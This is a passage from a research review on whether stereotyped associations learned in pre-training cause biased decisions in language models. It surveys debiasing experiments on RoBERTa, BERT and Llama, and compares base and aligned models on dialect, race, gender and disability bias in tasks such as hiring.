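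As a rough calculation from Bai and colleagues' odds ratio of 2.68, moving from no association to the maximum raises the chance of a stereotypical decision from 50% to 73% when there is no other evidence. If evidence in the file points against the stereotype strongly enough to lower the starting chance to 5%, the same association raises it only to about 12%. This assumes that the association multiplies the odds equally in both cases, which no one has tested. Evidence also helps only if it separates the candidates, because even a weak association can decide a near-tie.

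GPT-4 was less biased, though not perfectly fair, when Bai and colleagues asked it a yes-or-no question about one person instead of having it choose between two. It usually approved of female students studying science, even though it tended to give science to the man when it had to divide two subjects between a man and a woman. A model that scores each applicant can treat two people equally, which it can't do when it must assign them different roles. Gao and Kreiss found that counting a model's choices often exaggerates bias compared with measuring the probabilities behind them.

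The way a choice is presented can reverse the direction of a model's bias. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) describes a study by Huy Nghiem and colleagues in which models preferred candidates with female names when choosing from a group, but suggested lower salaries for women than for equally qualified men when considering one person at a time. A single score for how strongly a model associates men with success could not predict both results.

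How to interpret a correlation between association scores and decisions depends on how similar the two tests are. If a model associates Julia with weddings and then chooses her to lead the wedding workshop, the decision almost repeats the association test. In the Chilean study, the association test was to guess where someone with a given surname had probably studied, while the decision task was to judge how well an applicant met stated criteria. A model can rely on a stereotype in the first task and still treat the surname as irrelevant in the second.

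None of these studies varied all three features separately. The Chilean study, for example, neither made applicants with elite and common surnames compete for one place nor removed most of the evidence from their files. Testing those versions would show whether the models can disregard a surname in general or only when each applicant has a detailed file and is scored separately.

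## Experiments that debias a model before it is trained for a task

Experiments can test more directly than correlations whether associations cause biased decisions. Researchers weaken the associations in one copy of a pre-trained model, train that copy and the original on the same task examples, and compare their decisions. Since the examples are the same, biased examples alone cannot explain a difference between the two models. If the bias transfer hypothesis is right, the model with weaker associations should treat groups more equally.

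These experiments can mislead. A method may lower an association score without removing the association, or it may make the model less accurate. Many methods also involve extra training, which can change decisions by itself. To separate this effect from the effect of debiasing, researchers can give a control copy of the model the same amount of extra training without debiasing.

### Altering RoBERTa before fine-tuning

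Steed and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on RoBERTa with two tasks. The first was to identify occupations from the scrubbed Bias in Bios biographies. They measured RoBERTa's decisions by dividing the true positive rate for people who use "she" by the rate for people who use "he". The second was to flag toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. For this task, they measured how often RoBERTa wrongly flagged harmless comments that mention one of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim", relative to harmless comments in general.

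For the biographies, they measured associations with the pronoun probability test. For the comments, they had RoBERTa complete sentences that describe a gay or Muslim person, for example, and a separate classifier rated how negative its 20 likeliest words were. They then altered the model before fine-tuning in three ways:

- Random weights: they skipped pre-training and fine-tuned a model with random starting values, which has no associations from pre-training.
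- Noise: they added random numbers to RoBERTa's embeddings, drawn from either a uniform or a normal distribution.
- SentDebias: they subtracted the gender component of each embedding, multiplied by a number γ between −50 and 50. They used this method only for the biographies.

With a single gender direction v, the last method turns an embedding h into h − γ(h · v)v, so the new gender component is (1 − γ) times the old one. Setting γ to 1 removes the component, as in ordinary SentDebias. Setting γ to 50 reverses it and makes it 49 times as large, while setting γ to −50 makes it 51 times as large in the same direction.

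The table shows how closely the pattern of bias across occupations or identity terms still matched that of ordinary RoBERTa. A correlation of 1 means the pattern did not change.

| Intervention | Biographies, associations | Biographies, decisions | Comments, associations | Comments, decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | −0.08 | 0.93 | −0.21 | 0.64 |
| Uniform noise | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
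| Normal noise | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| SentDebias, γ = 50 | 0.87 | 0.96 | – | – |

In the first row, RoBERTa had no pre-training and so none of its original associations. After fine-tuning, it still made almost the same pattern of errors on the biographies, and its accuracy fell only from 86.3% to 80.4%. The biographies alone were therefore enough to teach the model the bias.

The size of the bias hardly changed either. At every strength of SentDebias, RoBERTa was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon who uses "he" as one who uses "she". This is weaker evidence than the random-weights result, because SentDebias lowered the association scores without changing their pattern much. The pattern still correlated at 0.87 with the original even at γ = 50.

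The comments were a partial exception, because noise and random weights modestly reduced the typical bias against an identity term. The largest biases, such as the one against "gay", still stayed the same or grew. Accuracy also fell sharply in some of these models, from 94.3% to 67.4% with random weights, so the changes in bias may not come from the altered associations alone.

### What the fine-tuning data explain

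Before any intervention, RoBERTa's association scores did correlate with its decisions, at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity terms. Steed and colleagues suspected that the same cultural patterns in the pre-training text and the task data had caused both. To check, they used a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. For the biographies, its main terms were

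log(true positive rate ratio) = a + b × association score + c × share of women in the occupation's biographies

Without the share of women, b was 0.043, so occupations that RoBERTa associated more with women had slightly higher ratios. Including it changed b to −0.068, and c was 0.485. The share of women in the task data thus explained all of the positive link between associations and decisions.

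Across all the pre-trained versions, the ratio was 6.5% higher when the share of women was 10 percentage points higher. It was only 0.5% higher when the association score was 0.3 lower, which is about as much as SentDebias lowered the score for nurses.

Associations from pre-training mattered more for the comments. They had their own effect on false alarms, though a smaller one than the task data had. A rise of one standard deviation in negative associations went with 3.7% more false alarms, while a rise of 10 percentage points in the toxic share of an identity term's mentions in the task data went with 6.3% more.

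The regression is correlational, and the share of women in an occupation's biographies may reflect other differences between occupations. The 140 data points for unmodified RoBERTa also contain only 28 different decision scores, because each occupation appears five times, once for each test sentence.

### Why fixing the data did not help either

If the share of women caused the gap, equalising it should have closed the gap. Steed and colleagues tried this by removing biographies until each occupation had as many women as men. The pre-trained model's gaps barely changed, and they correlated at 0.94 with the original gaps.

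The results for the comments were similar. Even after the researchers removed every comment that mentioned an identity term, the pattern of false alarms in pre-trained RoBERTa correlated at 0.93 with the original pattern. The model classified the word "gay" on its own as toxic. Steed and colleagues think it learned this from pejorative uses of the word in its pre-training text.

The original pattern disappeared only when they removed both sources, by deleting all comments with identity terms and skipping pre-training. The correlation then fell to 0.09. Even a few comments with a term like "gay" brought the bias back.

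This suggests that pre-training and the task data can each produce the bias on their own. Removing only one source would then leave the bias in place, so someone who tested them one at a time might conclude that neither mattered. On this reading, SentDebias may have failed because the task data still taught the same bias, so its failure doesn't show that associations from pre-training are harmless.

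Another possible explanation for the result with the biographies is that leaving out some of the men's biographies equalises the numbers but doesn't change how people write about women and men. If the biographies of female surgeons mention teaching more often, for instance, a classifier trained on equal numbers may still mistake these surgeons for professors. Steed and colleagues describe the share of women as only a proxy for bias in the data.

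### More models and other debiasing methods

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, tested whether the result holds for other models and methods. They took seven versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, and debiased each in three ways before fine-tuning:

- Context-debias trains the model further so that its embeddings of words like "doctor" are at right angles to those of gendered words.
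- Counterfactual data augmentation swaps gendered words in a text, for example turning "the doctor treated his patient" into "the doctor treated her patient", and trains the model on the result.
- Dropout randomly switches off more of the model's connections during further training, which may stop it from learning unwanted links between words.

All three methods lowered association scores, including those on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. After fine-tuning, however, the debiased models were generally more biased than the originals on Bias in Bios. They were also more biased on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In that test, a model should not conclude from "The accountant ate a bagel" that a man ate it or that a woman did.

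Bias fell on only one task, judging how similar two sentences are, which is close to an association test.

Kaneko and colleagues suggest that the models relearned biases from the task data. A model can learn a bias from an example's wording or from its label, such as a label marking "A nurse is walking" as implying "A woman is walking". As evidence, they note that masculine words outnumbered feminine ones in all three datasets, and that bias rose in the most models on the tasks with the greatest imbalance.

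| Task | Training examples | Masculine words per feminine word |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 5,700 | 1.6 |
| Biographies | 251,000 | 1.7 |
| Natural language inference | 392,700 | 2.5 |

But the tasks with more imbalance also had more training examples, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Kaneko and colleagues suggest that similarity training had less effect on the debiased models because it was so short.

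They also measured bias every 500 steps during fine-tuning and found that it rose in both debiased and original models. The rise alone does not prove that a debiased model is relearning what debiasing removed, because a classifier that has not yet learned a task can't favour anyone consistently, and its bias may rise simply as it learns. Comparing the debiased model with the original at the same step is a better test, and in several cases the debiased model was already more biased early in training.

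In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) added error margins and a check on whether the debiasing worked. They used large versions of BERT and ALBERT and biographies of people in 14 occupations, seven dominated by women and seven by men. They tested Context-debias, SentDebias and models pre-trained on augmented text. For comparison, they also augmented the biographies by adding a copy of each with the names and gendered words swapped.

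To see how much gender information was left before fine-tuning, the researchers trained a classifier to tell female words from male ones, then applied it to stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer". An accuracy of 50% would mean that these words' embeddings no longer reveal the stereotype. The table also shows the average absolute change in a model's predicted probability when only the gendered words in a biography are changed.

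| Debiasing | Stereotyped words classified by gender, BERT | True positive rate gap, BERT (points) | True positive rate gap, ALBERT (points) | Effect of swapping gender, BERT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 13.5 | 13.8 | 5.1 |
| Context-debias | 62% | 14.0 | 13.7 | 5.1 |
| Augmented pre-training text | 75% | 13.2 | 14.2 | 4.7 |
| SentDebias | 76% | 13.2 | 14.5 | 0.7 |
| Augmented biographies | 78% | 12.2 | 12.1 | 0.8 |
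| Augmented text and biographies | 75% | 11.6 | 11.5 | 0.7 |

None of the three methods clearly reduced the true positive rate gap when the biographies stayed the same. Tokpo and colleagues conclude that changing the biographies works better, and the averages support this for both models. But the improvements are small compared with the error margins on the gaps, which are mostly two to three points.

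SentDebias almost eliminated the effect of swapping gender but left the gap between women and men in place, as deleting the gender feature did in the scoring example. The effect of SentDebias may also have lasted because Tokpo and colleagues applied it to the representation of the whole text, whereas Steed and colleagues edited word embeddings. On a set of toxic comments, SentDebias reduced the effect of swapping gender in BERT from 11.6 to 6.9 points, but the gap in true positive rates rose from 4.4 to 7.4.

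The study also raises doubts about how well association scores show whether debiasing has worked. In BERT, Context-debias reduced the effect size on a version of WEAT from 1.68 to 0.26 but raised bias on the pronoun probability test from 1.30 to 1.65. SentDebias had no effect on the WEAT result but lowered bias on the pronoun test to 0.51.

Tokpo and colleagues therefore criticise Steed and colleagues for combining SentDebias with the pronoun test. They argue that the method mainly neutralises the pronouns the model is predicting, so the bias score falls even if the occupations keep their associations. However, when they reversed the test by having BERT predict the occupation from the pronoun, SentDebias still gave the lowest bias. The criticism also doesn't apply to the experiment with random weights, which did not use SentDebias.

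### When debiasing survives further training

A more optimistic result comes from Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They trained RoBERTa on one task with measures against bias, replaced its output layer, and fine-tuned it on a second task without such measures. They used two methods in the first task:

- Explanation regularisation checks how much a prediction changes when a word such as "Muslim" is missing, and penalises the model for large changes.
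- Adversarial debiasing trains a second classifier to read gender or dialect from RoBERTa's representations, while RoBERTa learns to make this impossible.

The study also includes a control that went through the same two rounds of training without debiasing, to separate the benefit of debiasing from that of extra training. In the table, lower scores mean less bias. The hate speech datasets come from the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. The score for each is the sum of differences in false positive rates across group terms.

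| First task, then second task | Second task only | Both tasks, no debiasing | Both tasks, debiasing in the first | Second task only, with debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab, then more Gab posts | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront, then Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab, then Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Tweets, then other tweets: harmless African American English tweets flagged (%) | 21.2 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 22.5 |
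| Biographies, then more biographies: true positive rate gap (points) | 13.8 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| Biographies, then coreference: accuracy gap on WinoBias (F1 points) | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 | – |

Debiasing in the first task gave a lower score than the control in every row. The benefit was clearest for the two sets of Gab posts, where the score fell from 17.7 to 10.0. It was also clear for the tweets, where debiasing during the second task didn't help. In the other rows, the difference from the control was small compared with the variation between training runs. Much of the apparent improvement over training on the second task alone came from the extra training. In the last row, training on biographies first made coreference more biased, and debiasing only partly made up for this.

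To explain why some debiasing survives, Jin and colleagues tracked how strongly group words affected the hate speech predictions. Debiasing had reduced this effect and how much it tended to change during training. Training on the second task could then start from a model in which relying less on group words did not conflict with accuracy.

Freezing everything except the output layer did not reliably preserve the reduction in bias. When Jin and colleagues tried it, bias fell further in the move from Stormfront to Gab but rose in the move from Gab to Stormfront. With the tweets, freezing lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 83.3%, and the share of harmless African American English tweets that the model flagged rose from 18.8% to 35.2%.

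Kaneko and colleagues attribute their different result to having tested more models and debiasing methods, but the studies also debiased different things. Jin and colleagues trained RoBERTa not to make decisions in a biased way, and in the hate speech experiments the second task involved the same kind of decision. The other studies weakened general associations and then trained the models for a task. The results for biographies conflict much less. Jin and colleagues reduced the gap by only 0.6 points compared with their control, even though both rounds of training used the same kind of biography.

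### Debiasing during the task

Orgad and colleagues worked in the reverse order, reducing bias in a model's decisions during fine-tuning and then measuring what had changed inside it. They tried leaving out biographies to balance the data (as described in the section on theory), repeating some biographies, and removing names and gendered words. In each case, they then retrained only RoBERTa's output layer on the original biographies.

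They measured how easily gender could be read from RoBERTa's representations by calculating how compactly people's genders can be recorded using them. A score of about 1 means the representations don't help, and higher scores mean gender is easier to read. The gaps in the table are averages over 28 occupations, calculated from the totals in the study.

| Biographies used for fine-tuning | Readability of gender | True positive rate gap (points) | Gap after retraining the output layer (points) |
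|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1 | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| Balanced by repetition | 8.5 | 7.7 | 9.3 |
| Balanced by leaving some out | 3.6 | 5.7 | 7.7 |
| Scrubbed | 1.7 | 7.2 | 7.1 |

Leaving biographies out reduced the gap most, but gender was still almost as readable as after ordinary fine-tuning, and retraining undid most of the reduction. Scrubbing reduced the gap less but made gender much harder to read, and its benefit lasted through retraining. Repeating biographies made gender twice as readable, and after retraining the gap was larger than with the original data.

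In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues kept the pre-trained RoBERTa model fixed and trained only an output layer. When they balanced the layer's training data by leaving biographies out, the average gap fell from 11.0 to 5.8 points. A model's decisions can therefore become much less biased without any change in its internal associations.

This success with balanced data seems to contradict Steed and colleagues, who found that balancing barely helped. One likely reason is that Orgad and colleagues balanced biographies that still contained names and pronouns. If 85% of the software engineers in the training data are men, "he" is a useful clue to the occupation, but it stops being useful when the numbers of men and women are equal. Steed and colleagues used scrubbed biographies, which lacked this clue, so balancing had less to correct.

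For coreference, debiasing during task training changed the model more deeply. Orgad and colleagues added gender-swapped copies of the training sentences, which reduced the F1 gap on WinoBias from 6.6 to 2.3 points and made gender harder to extract from the model's internal representations. After they retrained the output layer on the original sentences, the gap was 3.7 points, compared with 6.1 for a model without debiasing.

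Readability also predicted bias much better for coreference than for biographies. It explained 82% of the variation in the WinoBias gap between models, but only 5% of the variation in the true positive rate gap on biographies. The figure for biographies rose to 45% after retraining. Developers may thus be able to use the readability of gender to predict whether a bias will return when they reuse a model, even if it predicts little about the model's current decisions. CEAT, which measures associations, explained no more than 4% of the variation for biographies before or after retraining.

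### Unlearning stereotypes about income and credit

Newer models give somewhat stronger evidence that weakening associations can help. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness*, tested Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3, three generative models that had gone through alignment training. They first trained the models to unlearn stereotypes about gender and money, using questions such as "Who are wealthy?" with the possible answers "men" and "women". The training combined four aims:

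- Make the stereotypical answer less likely.
- Make the opposite answer more likely.
- Keep the two probabilities close together, by penalising the square of their difference.
- Keep the model's answers to unrelated questions close to those of the original.

The third aim is necessary because training can easily replace one bias with another. When Arzaghi and colleagues trained Gemma only to give the opposite answer, its probability on questions about poverty rose from 21% to 98%.

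With all four aims, Llama's association gap on questions about poverty fell from 0.560 to 0.059. The largest reported reduction, 94.9%, is for Phi-3, whose gap fell from 0.565 to 0.029. However, the average probabilities in the same table, 0.709 for women and 0.291 for men, give Phi-3 an original gap of only 0.418. On questions about wealth, Phi-3's average probabilities were almost equal before unlearning, at 0.506 for men and 0.494 for women, and moved apart to 0.572 and 0.428 afterwards, yet the paper reports that this gap fell from 0.358 to 0.144. The reported gaps may be averages of the size of the gap on each question, in which case opposite biases wouldn't cancel out.

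The researchers then used the models to predict whether people were employed, whether they earned more than $50,000 a year and whether they were good credit risks. They turned each person's record into short statements, including one that gave the person's sex. In one version, they kept the language model fixed and trained a simple classifier on its representations. In the other, they fine-tuned the model to answer "yes" or "no" by training a small number of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The table shows the demographic parity gap between women and men before and after unlearning.

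| Model and use | Employment | Income | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, fixed | 0.084 → 0.071 | 0.302 → 0.299 | 0.079 → 0.073 |
| Gemma, fixed | 0.071 → 0.054 | 0.303 → 0.301 | 0.063 → 0.067 |
| Phi-3, fixed | 0.075 → 0.063 | 0.303 → 0.302 | 0.038 → 0.024 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 0.051 → 0.045 | 0.308 → 0.303 | 0.050 → 0.118 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned | 0.047 → 0.039 | 0.313 → 0.303 | 0.107 → 0.078 |
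| Phi-3, fine-tuned | 0.075 → 0.073 | 0.342 → 0.331 | 0.138 → 0.070 |

The gap fell in 16 of the 18 comparisons, but usually by much less than the association gap. It fell by 3% to 24% for employment and by at most about 3% for income. The results are averages over three splits of the data into training and test sets, without error margins. The study also has no control model that received extra training without unlearning, so the extra training itself may have caused some of the small improvements.

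Arzaghi and colleagues also report an 82% improvement in demographic parity, from 0.080 to 0.014, between two versions of the fixed Llama model on the employment task. Both versions used counterfactual data augmentation, which here means adding a copy of each training record with the person's sex reversed. Only one had also gone through unlearning.

| Fixed Llama model, employment | Original records | Augmented records |
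|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.084 | 0.080 |
| After unlearning | 0.071 | 0.014 |

Each method did little alone, but together they almost closed the gap. The same happened with the fixed versions of Gemma and Phi-3, whose gaps fell to 0.014 and 0.016. This is consistent with the suggestion from the experiments on toxic comments that the model and the task data could each maintain the bias. But the combination did not have this effect when the researchers fine-tuned the models or used them to predict income. For example, the fine-tuned Llama model had a gap of 0.050 for employment with both methods and 0.051 with neither.

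In the employment data, 51% of the men and 41% of the women had jobs, so even a perfect classifier would have a demographic parity gap of 0.10. Differences in error rates are therefore a useful check. For the fixed Llama model, the differences between women and men in true and false positive rates originally added up to 0.268. Unlearning alone again had only a small effect, reducing the total to 0.258, while both methods together reduced it to 0.167.

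The credit results are the least certain. After unlearning, the parity gap of the fine-tuned Llama model more than doubled, from 0.050 to 0.118, and its combined difference in error rates rose from 0.130 to 0.240. But the dataset contains only 1,000 people, so a few decisions can change the result a lot. If a test set included 60 women, four more rejections among them could widen the parity gap by 0.067, almost all of Llama's increase. The same uncertainty applies to Phi-3's improvement from 0.138 to 0.070.

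## Comparisons of models before and after alignment training

Most language models that people use have gone through alignment training, which usually teaches them not to demean social groups. The training clearly changes how models talk about these groups, but they may still make unfair decisions.

### What a matched pair can show

Some developers publish both the model that comes straight from pre-training, often called the base model, and a version that has also gone through alignment training. Differences between the two can't come from pre-training, because they share it, whereas differences between unrelated models, such as GPT-4 and Llama, could.

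Alignment training usually starts with fine-tuning on examples of good answers. Preference training then makes answers that people preferred more likely than those they rejected. Both stages also teach the model to answer in the requested format, so a change in its decisions may have nothing to do with training on fairness. Base models tend to continue a text instead of answering a question, so researchers sometimes have to prompt the two versions differently.

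*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared the base version of OLMo 7B with two aligned versions. The models wrote more than three million texts about people in 220 occupations. The researchers measured how far the balance of male and female words for each occupation was from an even split. The average distance was 0.35 for the base model (equivalent to an 85 to 15 split) and 0.21 and 0.25 for the aligned versions.

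The average combines changes in opposite directions. The base model wrote about men in most occupations, and alignment training raised the share of women almost everywhere. In computing and mathematics, the distance from an even split fell from 0.37 to 0.01 in one aligned version. In healthcare support, which had been almost balanced, it rose from 0.02 to 0.25 in the same version and to 0.37 in the other. Some of the change may come from the prompts, since the base model completed unfinished sentences while the aligned versions answered questions. The models also didn't select or rate anyone, so the study concerns representational harm.

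### What stays inside the model

Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, examined whether training changes a model's associations or only its output. They fine-tuned three models on more than 12,000 examples meant to reduce gender bias, many of them from WinoBias, StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and BBQ. All three models had already gone through alignment training, so the "before" versions are not base models.

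They used the same neutral prompts, such as "My friend is a nurse", for two measures:

- Expressed bias: the model continues the text 60 times for each occupation, and another model labels each continuation female, male or neutral. The score is the number of female texts minus the number of male texts, divided by 60.
- Internal bias: the researchers take the model's representation at the end of the prompt and measure how far it extends along a gender direction, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with words.

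Fine-tuning changed Llama 3.1 8B's expressed score for electricians from −0.90 to −0.17, or from 54 more male than female texts to about 10 more. The internal differences between occupations shrank only slightly and were still larger than differences along random directions. The order of the occupations by internal score still matched their order by expressed bias in the original model.

To test whether the model used these associations, Bouchouchi and colleagues removed the gender direction from every layer as it generated text. They scored how much expressed bias varied between occupations. Before fine-tuning, removing the direction lowered this score from 0.44 to 0.08, about as much as fine-tuning did. When they prompted the fine-tuned model to describe people as was typical in the 1950s, the score was 0.39, and removing the direction lowered it to 0.11.

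The 1950s prompt is weak evidence of hidden bias because it asks for stereotypes, and a model could answer it from knowledge of history. More ordinary tasks provide better evidence. Fine-tuning reduced the variation from 0.28 to 0.08 when Llama wrote short texts for people learning English, but it did not reduce the bias when Llama wrote bedtime stories. A developer who had tested only short completions would have missed the bias in the stories.

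A model's refusal to answer can also hide a preference. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) asked ten aligned models which of ten social groups best fitted a description, such as a strong job candidate. The models often refused, and many bias tests count a refusal as fair. When the researchers suppressed the internal signal linked to refusing, the models answered most questions and chose some groups far more often than others. But refusing is arguably the right response to such a question. Comparing two CVs for a recruiter is a different task, which a model will normally do, so the study can't show whether these preferences affect hiring.

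### When a prompt does not name race

Safeguards against racial bias may depend on the model detecting that a prompt is about race. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Aligned but Blind* with the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B. They used explicit prompts to ask how far the model agreed with statements linking "black" to negative words, guilt or weapons. They used implicit prompts to ask it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet", as Bai and colleagues had done.

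| Prompt | Base model, biased answers | Aligned model, biased answers | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |
| Implicit, with names such as DeShawn and Jake | – | 38.5% | 50% |
| Implicit, with a prefix about colour | – | 93.6% | 50% |

Alignment training lowered explicit bias but raised implicit bias. Sun and colleagues think the aligned model reads "black" and "white" as colours, so the prompt does not trigger its safeguards. The results with names and with the colour prefix fit this explanation.

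Researchers also tested the smaller Llama 3 8B by copying its representation of "black" or "white" from an implicit prompt into a question about whether a hidden word refers to race or colour. With the copied representation, the aligned version favoured "colour", while the base version favoured neither answer strongly.

Their remedy is to make the model more aware of race, the opposite of erasure. When they replaced the representations of "black" and "white" with ones taken from the phrase "Race: black and white", implicit bias in the aligned 8B model fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning the model's early layers on 431 examples that treat the words as racial lowered implicit bias to 42.3% and explicit bias from 61.1% to 11.5%. But the fine-tuned model more often failed to answer even when the text contained enough information. The share of such responses rose from 0.7% to 3.7%, and to 16.8%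 when the researchers fine-tuned all layers.

It is less clear that alignment training increased racial bias. Many revolvers are black in color, and Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. When the prompts used names, which identify people rather than colors, the aligned model linked the Black names with negative words less than half the time. Both kinds of prompt measure only associations, so the experiment can't show how either version of the model would treat an applicant.

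Dialect is a more realistic way for a text to suggest race without naming it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models tweets in African American English and in standard American English. One set paired tweets with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". The researchers then compared the probabilities that the models assigned to different descriptions of the writer. They call this method matched guise probing, and it adapts an older experiment in which people judge recordings of speakers in two dialects.

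The models linked African American English with less prestigious jobs. Cook, soldier and guard were among the occupations they associated most with the dialect, while psychologist, professor and economist were among the least. Hofmann and colleagues also gave the models invented trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants described as having committed murder, they favoured the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. No court would decide a case this way, and more evidence might reduce the effect of dialect.

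Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had been trained with human feedback. They rated how favorable the adjectives each model linked most strongly with African Americans were, on a scale from −2 to 2. When the prompt named the group, the average rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. When only the dialect suggested that the speaker was African American, the average stayed negative, at −1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5, and the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison covers only adjectives, so it doesn't show how human feedback affected the decisions about jobs and trials. GPT-3.5 may also differ from GPT-3 in ways unrelated to this training.

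Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, avoided the second problem by training Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B themselves. They applied three methods of preference training to Llama and one to Mistral. None of the methods changed the overall pattern of dialect associations much, but associations with named racial groups changed more easily. When the texts in the two dialects had different meanings, almost every model still linked African American English with less prestigious jobs. Personality associations were less uniformly negative than in the earlier study. Llama linked both very unfavourable and very favourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with standard English.

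Dialect bias may persist partly because of the training signal. Some alignment methods use a reward model, a separate model that scores answers to predict which ones people would prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models generally give higher scores to answers in mainstream white English, even when the user writes in African American English. Hofmann and colleagues add that common datasets of human feedback contain no examples for training models to treat the two dialects equally.

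Newer models have the same bias. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models rated writers of African American English as less hireable, and the difference was significant for 14 of them. All 19 also rated these writers significantly lower on education and professional tone. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found more bias when models compared the two versions of a tweet directly than when they rated each version separately. This matches earlier evidence that models show more bias when they must choose between two people.

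### Hiring decisions in ten matched pairs

The most direct evidence on decisions comes from Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*. They tested 20 aligned models and nine base models, which together form ten matched pairs because two aligned models share a base. The experiment had four steps:

1. For each of 177 American occupations, generate 100 candidates with different education, experience, grades and skills, using official labour-market data.
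2. Turn each candidate into a CV and make eight versions of it, covering every combination of male or female, Black or white, and disabled or not. The CV states these attributes in a separate block.
3. Draw 400 pairs of CVs per occupation, always from two different candidates.
4. Give the model the job requirements and both CVs, and have it answer "1" or "2".

Each model therefore made 70,800 choices. Since the candidates in a pair differ in both qualifications and identity, Wang and colleagues used a regression to separate the two:

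log(chance of choosing A / chance of choosing B) = sum of (weight × difference between A and B)

The sum includes weights for gender, race, disability, each qualification and the order of the CVs. If A is a woman, B is a man and everything else is equal, only the weight for gender remains, which Wang and colleagues call the log discrimination ratio. A value of 0 means equal treatment, a positive value means the model favours the woman and a negative value means it favours the man.

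The aligned models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men (a weight of 0.119 on a logarithmic scale). When choosing between two such candidates, they picked the woman about 53% of the time. They chose Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than those without a disability. Every aligned model favoured women and all but two favoured Black candidates, but some favoured disabled candidates and others disfavoured them.

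The table shows the change in the ten matched pairs. Each percentage, calculated from the reported weights, is the chance of beating an otherwise identical opponent.

| Difference from the opponent | Weight, base | Weight, aligned | Chance of winning, base | Chance of winning, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman against man | 0.026 | 0.126 | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| Black against white | 0.019 | 0.096 | 50.5% | 52.4% |
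| Disabled against non-disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 50.5% | 52.4% |
| One more year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 52.3% | 59.9% |
| Grades one standard deviation higher | 0.142 | 0.496 | 53.5% | 62.2% |

Alignment training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413% and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. These percentages are large mainly because the advantages and the penalty were so small before the training.

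The training changed which candidates the models chose, not just the models' wording. But it moved the weights on race, gender and disability further from zero, and so further from equal treatment of equally qualified candidates. The models favor the same groups as human employers do for gender and disability, but not for race. In a meta-analysis of field experiments that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, Black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white applicants, disabled applicants received 41% fewer than non-disabled ones, and women received 4% more than men.

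The effects of identity also depended on the rest of the CV. After alignment training, general skills counted for more when the candidate was a woman, Black or disabled. At average qualifications, this added 0.140 to the log odds for women, 0.061 for Black candidates and 0.037 for disabled candidates. When a CV contained no work experience, which also hid the candidate's general skills, alignment training introduced a penalty for all three groups, the largest being 0.072 for disabled candidates. Economists call it statistical discrimination when an evaluator uses group membership to fill in missing information. The choices alone don't show whether the models' guesses about the groups were accurate.

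Wang and colleagues examined the alignment data of OLMo 3, the only family in the study with fully open training data, to explain why disabled candidates fared worse. Of 110,295 training examples about safety, 4.6% mention disability, 5.8% mention gender and 5.1% mention race. Examples that advocate equal standing are 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. This pattern fits the hiring results, but it is a correlation in one family of models. A direct test would be to add examples about disability, repeat the training and check whether the penalty shrinks.

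They also looked for the difference inside the 32B version of OLMo 3. They changed one candidate's stated identity and measured how far this moved the internal representation towards choosing that candidate. At the last layer, alignment training increased the effect by 0.267 for women and 0.440 for Black candidates, but lowered it by 0.083 for disabled candidates. Averaged over all layers, the change for disability was positive, at 0.049, but smaller than for gender or race. The last layer feeds directly into the choice between "1" and "2", so its values partly measure the decisions themselves rather than what caused them.

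### Fairness or insensitivity in base models

Identity had almost no effect on the base models' choices, but neither did qualifications, so this is weak evidence that the models were fair until alignment training made them biased. The regression explained almost none of their choices, with a pseudo-R² of about 0, compared with 0.29 for the aligned models. Wang and colleagues left out one base model because it so rarely gave a valid answer.

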